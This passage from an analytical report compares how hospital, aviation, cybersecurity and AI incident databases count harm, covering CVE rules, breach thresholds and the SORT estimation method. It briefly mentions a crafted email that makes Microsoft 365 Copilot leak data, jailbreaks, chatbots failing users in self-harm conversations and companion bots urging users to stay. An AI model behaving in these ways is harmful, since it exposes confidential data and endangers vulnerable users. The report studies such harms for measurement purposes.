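Detecting the first two problems requires data on many patients. The difference between two similar patients appears once someone compares them, and the last two problems might show up only if someone watched doctors at work. Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers send the FDA quarterly updates on how a device performs and where hospitals use it. This would add a second unit of record, one device over three months, alongside the individual event.

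Reporters already struggle to find suitable codes for ordinary devices. Between May and September 2026, they used the code for "Appropriate Device Problem Term/Code Not Available" 14,605 times and "Computer Software Problem" 9,388 times, according to openFDA, the FDA's public data service. These figures cover all medical devices, so they don't show how often AI was involved.

### Three searches of the same hospital stays

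Every system described so far depends on someone deciding to file a report. Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, tested how much harm this misses. They used three methods to look for harm in a random sample of 795 adult admissions to three large US hospitals in October 2004.

The first method used the hospitals' own voluntary reporting systems. The second used automated indicators that search the diagnosis codes from a patient's discharge. The third was the Global Trigger Tool, in which trained reviewers, usually nurses and pharmacists, check medical records for triggers such as an abnormal test result or a dose of an antidote. When they find one, they read further to see whether the patient was harmed, and a doctor makes the final decision.

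| Severity of harm | Record review | Automated indicators | Voluntary reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary, needed treatment | 204 | 23 | 0 |
| Temporary, led to or prolonged a hospital stay | 124 | 7 | 2 |
| Permanent | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Needed life-saving treatment | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Death | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 354 | 35 | 4 |

Record review found 354 events, about nine times as many as the other two methods combined. The three columns add up to the paper's total of 393, so the total treats every event as found by only one method. The methods may have found entirely different events, since *Predictive values of trigger tools for identifying adverse events in hospitalized patients* notes that one method may miss what another finds, or the paper may have counted some events twice. The gap between the methods is much too large for double counting to explain.

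Record review found far more events than the other methods at almost every level of severity, and only record review found the 14 events that needed life-saving treatment. The exception was deaths, where record review and the automated indicators each found four of the eight. Eight deaths are too few for a firm conclusion, but a hospital that cared only about deaths might rank the methods differently.

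At one hospital, a separate team read everything available about the sampled patients to provide a standard for comparison. The Global Trigger Tool identified 94.9 percent of the patients who had been harmed, the automated indicators 5.8 percent and voluntary reports none. All the researchers had ties to the institute that developed the tool and partly funded the study. They also chose hospitals with unusually strong safety programmes, so staff elsewhere may report less.

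The study is strong evidence about collection methods. All three searches covered the same admissions and counted the same unit, a harmful event, so the unit can't explain the difference in their results. A database that relies on volunteers to report incidents could miss nearly all of them even with a perfect unit of record.

The study reports the same harm in three units, though it doesn't test whether the unit changes what hospitals notice. Patients were harmed in 33.2 percent of admissions, and there were 49 events per 100 admissions because some patients were harmed more than once. The third rate is 91 events per 1,000 patient-days, where one patient-day is one person in hospital for one day. This rate probably covers only the 354 events from record review, because with an average stay of 4.8 days, all 393 events would give about 103 per 1,000 patient-days.

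Events per admission and events per patient-day can show different trends. Suppose a hospital has 49 events in 100 admissions of five days each, or 98 per 1,000 patient-days. If it shortens stays to four days and still has 49 events per 100 admissions, the rate per 1,000 patient-days rises to about 123 while the rate per admission stays the same. In the study, patients who were harmed stayed 7.7 days on average, compared with 3.5 for the others. A long stay gives more time for something to go wrong, and an injury can also lengthen the stay.

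Hospitals can use the same tool and unit and still get very different results. *Assessing the development and implementation of the Global Trigger Tool method* covers 14,706 records from public hospitals in Sicily. Reviewers found triggers in 37.9 percent of the records but harm in only 6.6 percent, a fifth of the American rate. The three American hospitals were referral centres that may have had sicker patients, and the Sicilian health system had adapted the tool. Stricter judgements by the 71 Sicilian review teams could also explain part of the difference.

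The amount of harm a study finds also depends on how it defines harm. Classen and colleagues counted any unintended physical injury that resulted from care and required extra monitoring or treatment, whether or not it was preventable. Earlier American studies used narrower definitions and found harm in less than 4 percent of admissions.

### Several reports, one flight

Voluntary reports can still be very useful if nobody treats them as a count of what happened. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the US aviation regulator since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics use it to report mistakes and dangerous situations. NASA removes details that could identify the people who report, and the regulator generally doesn't punish an accidental violation if the person reports it within ten days.

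The unit of record in NASA's aviation incident database is the event. If two planes come too close, both captains and a controller may each report it, and NASA's analysts combine their accounts into one record. One captain may have misheard an instruction that the controller remembers giving correctly, so the combined record is more useful than any single account.

NASA warns against using the database to work out how common a problem is. People choose whether to report, and some groups know the system better or have more reason to seek its protection. A hundred records of misheard instructions show that the problem exists and how it tends to happen, but not that it is twice as common as a problem with fifty records or that it is getting worse.

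### Which lessons carry over to AI

The drug regulators' rule would be fairly easy to adapt. A valid AI case could require an affected person, a reporter, a named system and a suspected harm. A report that a tenant lost a home because a landlord followed MyCity's advice would qualify, while a general claim that chatbots make people lonely would not. Editors would merge two reports about the same tenant but record ten tenants as ten cases, which they could still link to one incident.

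A system's name is a less reliable basis for grouping reports than a drug's name. A drug contains the same active ingredient in March and September, but complaints about MyCity in those months could concern different models. Splitting the complaints by version would solve this, but might leave too few cases to calculate a reporting odds ratio. Medical devices that use AI pose the same problem because their makers can update them after approval.

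Companies could also adapt the trigger method to their logs. In a hospital, the use of an antidote suggests that a patient received the wrong drug or too high a dose. When an AI agent manages a shop's stock, a command to restore files from a backup suggests that something deleted them. Other triggers could be a refund, or a user who returns to say that the AI's advice was wrong. Reviewers could use these triggers to choose which sessions to read in full, though none of them proves harm.

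Reviewers can do this with a sample of records. *Characterisations of adverse events detected in a university hospital* (Rutberg, Borgstedt Risberg and colleagues, 2014) reports a four-year study of a 650-bed Swedish hospital, based on 20 random records a month. A sample that small can track common problems but will usually miss rare ones. Language models might make larger samples affordable. *A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events* describes one such system for medical records, but warns that language models can invent details and may struggle to recognise uncommon events.

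The comparison fails because medical records and chatbot logs contain different information. A medical record covers the patient's care over time, so a reviewer can see both the wrong dose and the kidney failure two days later. A chatbot's log usually stops when the user closes the app. If a landlord reads bad advice and then turns a tenant away, the log contains the advice but not the refusal, and nobody keeps a file on the tenant that would connect the two.

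Many people harmed by AI don't know it. A rejected job applicant may not know that software ranked her, whereas someone whose skin turns yellow after starting a new drug knows something is wrong, and a doctor may suspect the drug. Hospital patients are often unaware of errors too, but a review of their records can still find the errors because it doesn't depend on patients complaining.

Record review should therefore work best for AI in organisations that keep a file on everyone they make decisions about, such as employers, banks and benefits offices. An auditor could draw files at random, as Classen and colleagues did, and so reach people who never complained. In Case D, where each refusal looks reasonable, the auditor would also have to compare refusal rates between the two groups.

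## What cybersecurity reporting shows about counting units

Computer security splits information about failures among several kinds of record, each with its own unit, whereas a medical device report puts the patient, the product and the fault on one form. One security catalogue lists types of weakness, and another lists particular vulnerabilities. Incident databases record attacks and mistakes, and breach notices give the number of people whose data was exposed.

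### One flaw in four kinds of record

Suppose a company sells three booking programs for clinics, and all three share code that doesn't check whether someone who asks for a patient's file has permission to see it. Attackers use this flaw against 40 clinics. Investigators confirm that the attackers copied files at 30 of them, taking 3,000 patients' files from each of five large clinics and 200 from each of 25 small ones.

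The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists the kinds of mistake that make software insecure. It already has an entry for missing permission checks, which also covers that mistake in unrelated programs. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability its own identifier. The three booking programs would get a single CVE identifier because they share the faulty code.

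Many security teams describe incidents using VERIS, a vocabulary that the telecoms company Verizon developed. Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report* (2024) uses "incident" for anything that undermines the secrecy or accuracy of information, or people's access to it. An incident counts as a breach only if someone has confirmed that data reached an unauthorised party.

| Record | What one entry stands for | Count for the booking flaw |
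|---|---|---|
| CWE | A type of weakness | 1, already on the list |
| CVE | A particular vulnerability | 1 |
| VERIS | A security incident | 40, of which 30 are breaches |
| Breach notice | One organisation's breach, with the number of people exposed | 30 notices covering 20,000 people |

Some of these records are linked more closely than others. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) require a CVE record to state the type or cause of the vulnerability, preferably with a CWE entry. They don't require the number of victims, so a reader who finds the one vulnerability needs another source to learn about the 40 clinics.

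### When several flaws share an identifier

The organisations that assign CVE identifiers decide whether two flaws count as separate vulnerabilities mainly by asking whether a programmer could fix one without fixing the other. In an example from their rules, a program writes past the end of its allotted memory only when a number grows too large for its space. These are two errors, but the first depends on the second, so they count as one vulnerability.

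| Situation | Identifiers |
|---|---|
| Two flaws that programmers can fix independently | Two |
| Two flaws that may or may not be independently fixable | One |
| Several products with the same flaw in shared code | One |
| Several products with the same flaw in separate code | One each |
| Several products that may or may not share the faulty code | One each |
| Several products that use another product's function insecurely, although a secure way exists | One for each known case |
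| Several products that use a function that nobody can use securely | One |

An assigner who can't tell whether two flaws need separate fixes gives them a single identifier, which lowers the count. But if the assigner can't tell whether two products share code, each product gets its own identifier, which raises the count.

Hosted services, which run on the supplier's own computers, can also receive identifiers. The rules forbid assigners from basing their decision only on the type of technology, and they name cloud services and AI as examples. A record that covers only hosted products carries a special tag.

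Even so, flaws in hosted programs can more easily go unrecorded. A supplier can often repair a hosted program without its customers doing anything, and the rules forbid assigning an identifier to a flaw that nobody intends or expects to disclose. The rules recommend but don't require disclosure if the flaw could cause significant harm or if other people need to act. If the booking company moved its programs from the clinics' computers to its own, it could have fewer CVE records even if its code didn't improve.

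### How the rules change a supplier's total

Suppose two suppliers each sell 12 products that lack the same permission check. The first used the same faulty library in all 12, so it has one CVE identifier. The second had a different team write the code for each product, and every team made the same mistake, so it has 12 identifiers. A buyer who compared the totals would think the second supplier much worse, though customers of both are equally exposed.

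The test has changed over the years. *CVE Counting* (2016), a draft from the CVE Program, proposed deciding how many identifiers to assign by whether vulnerabilities can be fixed independently, rather than by their type. If one program lacks a permission check in five places, a test based on type could put all five under one identifier, while the current test would normally assign five. Changes to the current rules don't apply to existing records, so a chart covering many years may mix several ways of counting.

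Suppliers can also influence how many flaws are recorded against their own products. The assigner whose area of responsibility fits best gets the first chance to decide whether a flaw receives an identifier, and that assigner is often the supplier of the faulty product. Others can dispute its decision. If a supplier's first repair is incomplete, the rules allow the assigner to give the remaining flaw a new identifier or keep the old one.

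Totals will also rise as more people and machines look for flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* reported that 50,000 to 70,000 CVEs were expected in 2026. The CVE Program has drawn up requirements for AI researchers who want to assign identifiers themselves, including checks that the supplier doesn't already assign its own. These requirements cover flaws in other companies' products, so they won't produce a catalogue of harmful behaviour by AI models.

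### The 500-person threshold

Under US health law, how a hospital must report a data breach depends on how many people it affects. If a breach affects 500 or more people, the hospital must notify the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) when it notifies the patients. If more than 500 of those patients live in one state, it must also tell the news media. For a smaller breach, the hospital must still tell the patients but can wait until after the end of the year to tell HHS.

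The HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Annual Report to Congress on Breaches of Unsecured Protected Health Information* gives these figures for breaches in 2024:

| | 500 or more people | Fewer than 500 people |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 663 | 74,299 |
| People affected | 242.9 million | 340,618 |
| Most common type | Hacking (81%) | Unauthorised access or disclosure (94%) |
| Investigations opened | 663 | 2 |

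If the two groups are combined, unauthorised access or disclosure accounts for 93 percent of the reports, but hacking accounts for 99 percent of the people affected. From these figures, an analyst could reasonably advise hospitals to stop sending letters to the wrong patients or to secure their servers, depending on whether the analyst counted reports or people.

An office with limited staff has good reason to start with the large breaches, which are less than 1 percent of the reports but involve 99.9 percent of the people. The threshold works much less well for small breaches that keep happening. Suppose a hospital sends five patients' test results to the wrong addresses every week for two years. This affects 520 people, but if the hospital counts each week as a separate breach, none of its 104 reports comes near the threshold. If it counted them all as one continuing breach, it would have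 to notify the department promptly and could expect an investigation. Counted separately, each breach would have roughly a 1 in 37,000 chance of being investigated at the 2024 rate.

For the same reason, the booking flaw would look smaller than it was. Only the five large clinics pass the threshold, so a list of large breaches would cover 15,000 of the 20,000 patients but omit 25 of the 30 clinics.

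Researchers who use such lists also leave out the incidents below the cutoff. *Business Associates' Involvement in US Health Care Data Breaches* analysed 6,612 breaches of 500 or more people reported between October 2009 and December 2025, and found that 54.9 percent were hacking or similar incidents. That finding is sound for large breaches, but there were about eleven times as many small breaches in 2024 alone as large ones in the whole study, and only 1 percent of those small breaches were hacking.

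Counts of people can also be unreliable, because they may include the same person more than once. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2025 Data Breach Report* found 8,019 official filings in 2025, which it grouped into 4,080 breaches affecting at least 375 million people. That is more than the US population, so the total probably includes many duplicates. About half of it comes from the February 2024 ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, whose final notification arrived in October 2025. HHS evidently counts the same attack under 2024, so adding its 2024 total to the Clearinghouse's 2025 total would count more than 190 million people twice.

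### How disclosure law shapes the VERIS Community Database

The VERIS Community Database is a public collection of security incidents drawn from news reports, blogs and other disclosures. Its entries differ greatly in size. The examples in *Prioritizing Security Spending* (Sarabi, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2015) include a hacked traffic sign in San Francisco that warned of a "Godzilla Attack" and a campaign that took down 1,000 Israeli websites.

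More than 200 entries describe errors at a single organisation, the US Department of Veterans Affairs. This count probably overstates how careless the department is compared with others, because it reports even minor incidents to Congress every month (Dissent, 2014, *Monthly reports to Congress show VA still experiencing hundreds of breaches*). The report for August 2014 listed 138 pieces of misdirected mail, 114 cases of mishandling and 92 unencrypted emails. A company that didn't have to publish such reports could make the same mistakes without appearing in the database.

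Sarabi and colleagues wanted to predict which kinds of incident an organisation should prepare for, using about 2,300 entries from 2013 and 2014. Counted individually, the department's errors would have made up roughly 9 percent of the data, so the researchers counted them as two incidents, one for each year, and treated repeated incidents at other organisations the same way. This was sensible for their purpose, but someone studying whether organisations learn from their mistakes would need the 200 entries they collapsed.

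The database's editors also introduced a bias when they selected cases. The Verizon RISK Team says in its notes that it chose most cases at random but picked some healthcare cases deliberately. The deliberate picks rose from none of the 1,199 cases in 2013 to 516 of 1,996, or 26 percent, in 2016. A researcher who charted healthcare's share of incidents would find a steep rise that the editors had partly created. The team labels these cases and publishes the numbers, so researchers who know about the selection can correct for it.

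The definition of a breach can reverse a finding. Verizon's 2019 report attributed 59 percent of healthcare breaches to insiders and 42 percent to outsiders, with some involving both. *2019 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report DBIR is out* (2019), a post on the news site DataBreaches.net, objects that the site's monthly figures show far more hacking by outsiders than incidents caused by insiders. The post suggests that ransomware explains the gap, because after most ransomware attacks nobody knows whether the criminals saw any data.

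Verizon counts a breach only when disclosure is confirmed, whereas HHS presumes that unauthorised access is a breach unless the organisation shows that the data was probably not compromised. In the booking example, Verizon would not count the ten clinics with no confirmed theft, but those clinics might still have to notify their patients. A hospital manager could therefore conclude that either staff training or network defence matters most, depending on which source they used.

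Such biases can affect advice. In an appendix to Verizon's 2024 report, the Center for Internet Security and the company HALOCK explain how they used the community database to build a risk score. The more often a type of equipment appears in the incidents, the higher its score, unless the organisation protects it well. If the law makes hospitals disclose lost paper files but does not make factories disclose hacked machines, paper will look riskier than it is. The Center and HALOCK rightly avoid calling the score a probability.

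A disclosure law can greatly increase the number of reported incidents. *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* (2023) notes that after Australia made breach reporting mandatory, notifications rose by 712 percent, to about eight times the number under the previous year's voluntary scheme. This increase doesn't mean that Australian companies became eight times less secure. But legal duties don't guarantee complete records. *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations* (2026) found significantly fewer notifications under a British reporting law than incidents that the country's cybersecurity agency had rated significant or highly significant.

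### Can a model's behaviour be one flaw?

Some AI failures fit a vulnerability catalogue well. For example, the crafted email that could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data affects a named product and lets an outsider obtain confidential information. A chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose of a painkiller in 2 percent of its answers is much harder to catalogue.

CVE would probably exclude the painkiller advice because it has no security impact. Nobody gains access to anything, and the service keeps running. Under the CVE rules, getting past an inherently imperfect safeguard also shouldn't normally count as a vulnerability. Many jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, could fall under this exception.

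A wider catalogue could include the chatbot's dangerous advice as a flaw. Ordinary software can also fail intermittently, so randomness alone is no reason to reject the record, but it makes it harder to tell when the flaw has been fixed. Suppose an update cuts the rate of dangerous advice from 2 to 0.2 percent. A tester asking 300 independent questions would have had a 99.8 percent chance of seeing the problem before the update, but would have only a 45 percent chance afterwards. More than half of such testers would see no failures and might close the record, although the chatbot still gives dangerous advice. The record therefore needs a target rate and a test large enough to check it.

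The test of independent fixability also works poorly, because the result depends on the fix. The company could retrain the model, change its standing instructions or add a filter for doses. Retraining might also reduce the chatbot's flattery, which would suggest that the two problems are one flaw, but a dose filter would leave the flattery unchanged, suggesting two. The CVE rule for doubtful cases would merge them, and in the extreme could put most of a model's unwanted behaviors under one identifier.

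It would be better to separate behaviours that testers can measure separately. But a tester could then split dangerous doses into one flaw for each drug, so catalogue editors would have to set the level of detail in advance, as medical regulators do with their lists of reactions.

Suppose five chatbots from different companies give the same dangerous advice. Three of the companies adapted the same open model, and two trained their own. If a model's weights count as code, the CVE rules would assign three identifiers, one shared by the three related chatbots and one for each of the others. If the companies kept their models' origins secret, the assigner would be uncertain and should assign five. Yet all five chatbots might have learned the advice from the same web pages, which would be a common cause without shared code.

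Security's separation of weakness types from vulnerabilities would be useful in an AI catalogue. The catalogue could have one entry for unsafe dosage advice as a weakness type, and a separate record for each model version with the test conditions and the measured rate. A behaviour that recurs within a version could then count as one flaw. It would still be unwise to compare companies by their number of flaws, because the total depends on how finely editors divide behaviours and how often each company releases a new version.

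### The AI Vulnerability Database and AI flaw reports

The AI Vulnerability Database already defines vulnerabilities more broadly than CVE, covering ethics and performance as well as security. It has separate entries for vulnerabilities and reports, so several reports can support one vulnerability. One report describes a language model that rates how positive a sentence is. The model showed bias by rating the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in [country]" differently depending on the country. Anyone can repeat the test, which makes this a much clearer flaw than occasional bad advice.

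The database is too small to show trends. Krawczyk and colleagues found 13 vulnerabilities from 2022, 27 from 2023 and none from later years, and ten reports in total. Because the database has fewer reports than vulnerabilities, it offers little evidence of whether the two-level structure works. The report on the film sentence has a 2025 number, although someone had described the bias on Twitter in March 2022, so a chart by year of record would place it three years late.

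In 2025, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed standard reports for AI flaws and a centre to coordinate disclosure. According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws*, people who find a flaw tend either to email the developer, and perhaps never hear back, or to shame the company on social media. Neither approach ensures that anyone fixes the flaw.

The proposal has since led to a working prototype. *FLARE-AI* (2026) presents an open-source reporting system that accepts flaws, hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents. Its developers worked with the AI Incident Database, the OECD, the model-hosting company Hugging Face, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, among others. According to the abstract, they first audited 12 existing reporting systems and found five recurring design problems, including unclear scope and difficulty finding out where to report.

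Anyone can fill out the form, which asks what kind of problem it is and adjusts the later questions to fit. The system produces a machine-readable report, which the user can choose to send to developers, government agencies or incident databases. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms* compares the system with the university's platform for coordinating reports of software vulnerabilities. In July 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) described the system as a demo that sent reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them.

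A shared form saves people from reporting the same flaw many times, but it doesn't settle how many records the flaw should have. One report about dangerous doses could be recorded as a flaw in the developer's tracker and as an issue in the AI Incident Database. If five users notice the same behaviour, the developer could receive five reports. Software projects already struggle with duplicate reports. Akrites, a Linux Foundation project, received thousands of vulnerability reports in its first two months, and its technology chief estimated that 30 percent were duplicates, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September*. AI reports would probably be harder to match, because the same underlying behaviour may produce quite different wording for two users. The recipients would need a common identifier and a shared rule for merging reports.

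### Harm without a defect

A more basic objection is that many AI harms involve no defect, so a flaw record has nothing to describe. The app that students in Almendralejo used to make fake nude images of classmates worked as intended. In Case C, where users gradually become dependent on a chatbot, every reply is acceptable. A catalogue limited to technical failures would also miss most of the incidents involving children discussed earlier, since researchers identified technical failure as the main cause in only about 15 percent of those incidents.

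In security, however, a flaw can be a design choice as well as a programming mistake. The CVE rules treat insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, even when the software works as designed. Under the rules, a design that was once accepted can also become a vulnerability as attitudes change, as happened with programs that send data without encryption. By analogy, a companion chatbot that by default asks users to stay when they try to leave could have a design flaw. The company could change the setting, and testers could confirm the change.

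The cybersecurity analogy doesn't cover harms from AI systems that work as intended. A voice-cloning tool that works well for film dubbing works just as well for scams, and no setting completely separates the two uses. A benefits office can also cause harm by trusting an accurate risk score too much. The fault then lies in the office's procedures, and procedures vary among offices using the same software. *FLARE-AI* can include such cases because it accepts incidents as well as flaws, but the record then has to describe what happened to someone, and counting flaws won't show how many people were affected.

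## Separating the effect of the unit from reporting habits and growth in use

The unit of record may matter less than the examples so far suggest. People may never notice most of the harm AI does, companies may keep quiet about much of the rest, and journalists may cover only the most striking cases. If so, changing the unit would only regroup the same unrepresentative set of events. People also use AI far more than they did two years ago, so counts would probably rise under any unit.

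There is good evidence for this view from medicine, where record review found far more harm than voluntary reporting did, even though both covered the same hospital stays and used the same unit.

### The path from harm to public record

Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that a harm must pass through before it appears in a public database. The last column below adds ways the unit of record can affect each stage.

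| Stage | What has to happen | How the unit can matter |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The harm occurs and someone is able to notice it | A reviewer who reads single requests can't see a user becoming dependent |
| Attribution | Someone recognises it as an AI failure | One rejected job application looks like any other |
| Recording | Someone makes a record, and the record survives | A log without user identifiers can't show repeated harm to one person |
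| Disclosure and reporting | The record reaches someone who reports it | A legal threshold for "a single incident" can exclude many small losses |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | Usually not at all |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | A database of events turns away a study of a pattern |

When one kind of harm is more likely than another to pass each stage, the gap between them grows with every stage because the chances multiply. Suppose there are 1,000 harms of each kind and six stages, and the first kind has a 90 percent chance of passing each stage while the second has a 50 percent chance. About 531 of the first kind and 16 of the second would reach the database. The first kind would look about 34 times as common, even if the database used the same unit for both.

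A harm can be detectable and recorded without being publicly linked to an algorithm. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of biased algorithms that people challenge in court, where it may take a lawsuit to establish that link and make the case public.

In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) analysed 962 incidents and 4,743 reports from the AI Incident Database. They warn that the incidents aren't a representative sample. News outlets favour surprising or controversial events, only a very small fraction of the incidents they report reach the database, and almost all of those were reported in English. Allmendinger and colleagues also note that incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies.

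The people who submit reports also shape the data. A few people have submitted hundreds of reports each, and the most active are current or former editors. Seven incidents concern police use of ShotSpotter, which locates gunfire from sound recordings. Richards and colleagues caution that the focus on ShotSpotter could be a sampling effect, because a small team of editors submitted many of the reports.

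Counting reports instead of incidents wouldn't solve this, because the number of reports partly depends on how long a submitter keeps looking for them. One prolific submitter told the researchers that they stopped looking for articles about an incident when new ones added nothing interesting, or when they ran out of time.

Public outrage also affects how many responses an incident draws. For example, students at a New Jersey high school circulated fake nude images of female classmates. The police hadn't recovered any images, but the database has 21 reports tagged as responses to the incident, and lawmakers took up the issue. By contrast, the researchers found only one response to incidents in which government use of AI had harmed the public, although some of these incidents involved wrongful arrests.

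Reporting habits also change over time, which distorts trends more than a constant bias would. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, describes two opposing effects. As AI attracts more attention, people report more incidents, so reports can rise along with use even if the technology is no more dangerous. But as AI becomes routine, each incident attracts less coverage. According to the paper, the second effect is probably much stronger. It also notes that companies that invest more in detection find more violations, so a careful company can look worse than a careless one.

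Reporting delays make the most recent counts too low. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean delay of 170 days for incidents involving driverless cars. If delays follow an exponential distribution with that mean and incidents occur evenly through the year, a count on 31 December would include only about 59 percent of the year's incidents. Waiting another three months would raise this to about 76 percent. An analyst who didn't correct for the delay could mistake the low count for an improvement in safety.

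### Comparisons that isolate the unit

To isolate the effect of the unit, an analyst has to keep the events and the reporting the same and change only the unit being counted. Mengesha and colleagues' work on wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition is a good example. Their software found six matching records in the AI Incident Database for 2022 and six for 2024, but it estimated that these records described a total of 6 arrests for 2022 and between 15 and 71 for 2024.

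The problem hadn't changed when counted by record, but it had grown by somewhere between 2.5 and 12 times when counted by arrest. The database and the software were the same, so the difference comes from the unit. The higher figures aren't necessarily right. A list from the American Civil Liberties Union has two documented cases for each year, and the researchers concluded that they couldn't classify the trend.

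The opposite comparison keeps the unit roughly constant and changes who reports. California requires every company that tests driverless cars on public roads to report collisions. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with 75 incidents from the AI Incident Database, which relies mostly on the press. The press-based data had no incidents in 57 percent of months from July 2014 to February 2025. The researchers concluded that statistical models of such data can't determine risk on their own, and that experts have to interpret the results.

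The bias can't be divided into a percentage from the unit and a percentage from reporting, because the two interact. Suppose a fleet of driverless cars has 200 crashes that injure 240 people, and newspapers cover only the 20 worst crashes, which injured 60 people. The newspapers have then covered 10 percent of the crashes but 25 percent of the injured people, so the size of the reporting gap depends on which unit is counted.

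These comparisons also cover only counts. To find out whether the unit changes what people investigate, researchers would still need an experiment like the one suggested earlier, in which two teams receive different summaries of the same requests.

### Asking a question that has a count as its answer

Mengesha and colleagues try to prevent some of this confusion by making analysts state exactly what they want to count. Their format is called SORT, after its four parts:

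- **Subject:** who or what is at risk
- **Opportunity:** what exposes them to the harm
- **Risk event:** the harm to count
- **Timeframe:** the period

An analyst puts these together as "Among [subject] that [opportunity], how many [risk event] per [timeframe]?" The subject can be a person, a conversation, a deployment or something else, so the same harm can produce several valid questions. For the MyCity chatbot, an analyst could ask:

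- Among MyCity's answers to questions about housing vouchers, how many were wrong in 2024?
- Among tenants with vouchers whose landlords had consulted MyCity, how many did the landlords turn away because of its advice in 2024?

The city could probably answer the first question from its logs. The second is closer to what matters, but perhaps nobody can answer it.

Analysts next estimate the number of harmful events and the exposure for two periods. Direct measurements are best. Without them, analysts combine partial sources, and if those are too weak, they ask experts for a plausible range. They should give up on the estimate if the experts can't agree or if the top of the range is more than 100 times the bottom.

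Analysts then compare the two trends. If exposure and harm per unit of exposure are both rising, the problem is "escalating". If exposure is rising but harm per unit of exposure is falling, it is "mitigating", even though total harm may still be growing. The problem is "concentrating" if exposure is falling but harm per unit of exposure is rising, and "receding" if both are falling.

Driverless cars show why it helps to adjust report counts for use. Under the US crash-reporting order, companies filed 537 relevant reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025, an increase of 90 percent. But the estimated distance driven rose from 57 million to 187 million miles, so the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 reports per million miles.

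The mileage for 2025 is an extrapolation that depends on the market share of Waymo, the largest operator. The researchers averaged two estimates of this share, 49 and 68 percent. The lower estimate alone would give a rate of about 4.4 per million miles, and the higher about 7.5. Both are below the rate for 2024, so the rate falls whichever estimate is used. Some crashes have several reports, but this affects the trend only if the number of reports per crash has changed.

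### Chatbots and self-harm

The self-harm study mentioned earlier covers a harm that is much harder to measure. In the SORT format, its question is: in how many conversations per year where US users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm does the chatbot encourage these or fail to discourage them?

| What Mengesha and colleagues counted | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database: matching records | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
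| AI Incident Database: individual cases | 2 | 6 | 3 times |
| AI Incident Database: estimated harms in the records | 2 | 10,014–110,025 | 5,000–55,000 times |
| OECD monitor: matching entries | 8 | 77 | 9.6 times |
| OECD monitor: individual cases after cleaning | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Estimated conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |

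Only six of the twelve records from 2025 describe individual people. Three report safety tests in which researchers got chatbots to respond badly, and the other three describe a general pattern. Removing duplicates and articles about chatbots in general reduced the OECD monitor's total even more.

After this sorting, both databases show a threefold rise in individual cases. Their agreement is reassuring, but they draw on many of the same news stories, and a rise from two cases to six could easily be chance. Under the researchers' procedure, the software should not report a trend when either year has fewer than three matching records, and the AI Incident Database had only two for 2024. The researchers used the database figures mainly as a minimum.

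It is still useful to see how the different causes would combine if all the estimates were right:

growth in records = growth in exposure × change in harm rate × change in share reported × change in records per case

Exposure tripled and the harm rate fell to 0.56 of its earlier level, so harmful conversations increased 1.7 times. Individual cases in the AI Incident Database increased 3 times, which would mean that the share of harm reaching the database had grown by 1.8 times. The number of records increased 6 times, so the mixture of cases, tests and general patterns would add another factor of 2:

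6 ≈ 3 × 0.56 × 1.8 × 2

The last factor would be 3.2 for the OECD monitor and at least 1,600 for the estimated harms inside the records. These numbers only illustrate the method, because they rely on a handful of cases and compare conversations with deaths and injuries. But they suggest that the unit, reporting and growth in use can all have effects of a similar size, except when someone counts the harms inside a record about a whole population, which makes the unit's effect far larger than the other two.

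### From a weekly rate to a number of conversations

The estimates in millions combine published figures about ChatGPT. Mengesha and colleagues first estimated that the number of people in the United States using any chatbot in a given week rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They then applied OpenAI's estimate that 0.15 percent of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Adding up the weekly results gives about 4 million for 2024 and 12 million for 2025.

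This is the weakest step because it changes the unit. OpenAI counts each user once a week, so the result counts user-weeks, not conversations. Someone who has five such conversations in a week counts once, while one conversation that continues for three weeks counts three times. The researchers acknowledge both problems. If affected users averaged two such conversations a week, the 12 million would become 24 million.

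The trend is more reliable than the total, because if the average number of conversations per affected user stayed the same, it would multiply both years' figures equally and exposure would still have tripled. But if the average rose from 1.5 to 2 a week, exposure would have quadrupled.

The fall in the harm rate doesn't depend on this step at all. To get the number of harmful conversations, the researchers multiplied the conversations seeking support by an assumed share of bad responses. Dividing one by the other therefore cancels out the number of users, and only the share of bad responses remains. They assumed that it was 60 percent until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent from October. The average was therefore 60 percent in 2024 and about 33 percent in 2025, which gives the ratio of 0.56. (The paper prints this division upside down, as 3/1.7, but gives almost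 the right answer.)

The result depends entirely on those three percentages. The last two are close to the failure rates of 23 and 9 percent that OpenAI found when it tested two versions of GPT-5. OpenAI deliberately filled the test with conversations likely to go wrong, and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. The totals of 2.4 million and 4 million harmful conversations could therefore be far too high.

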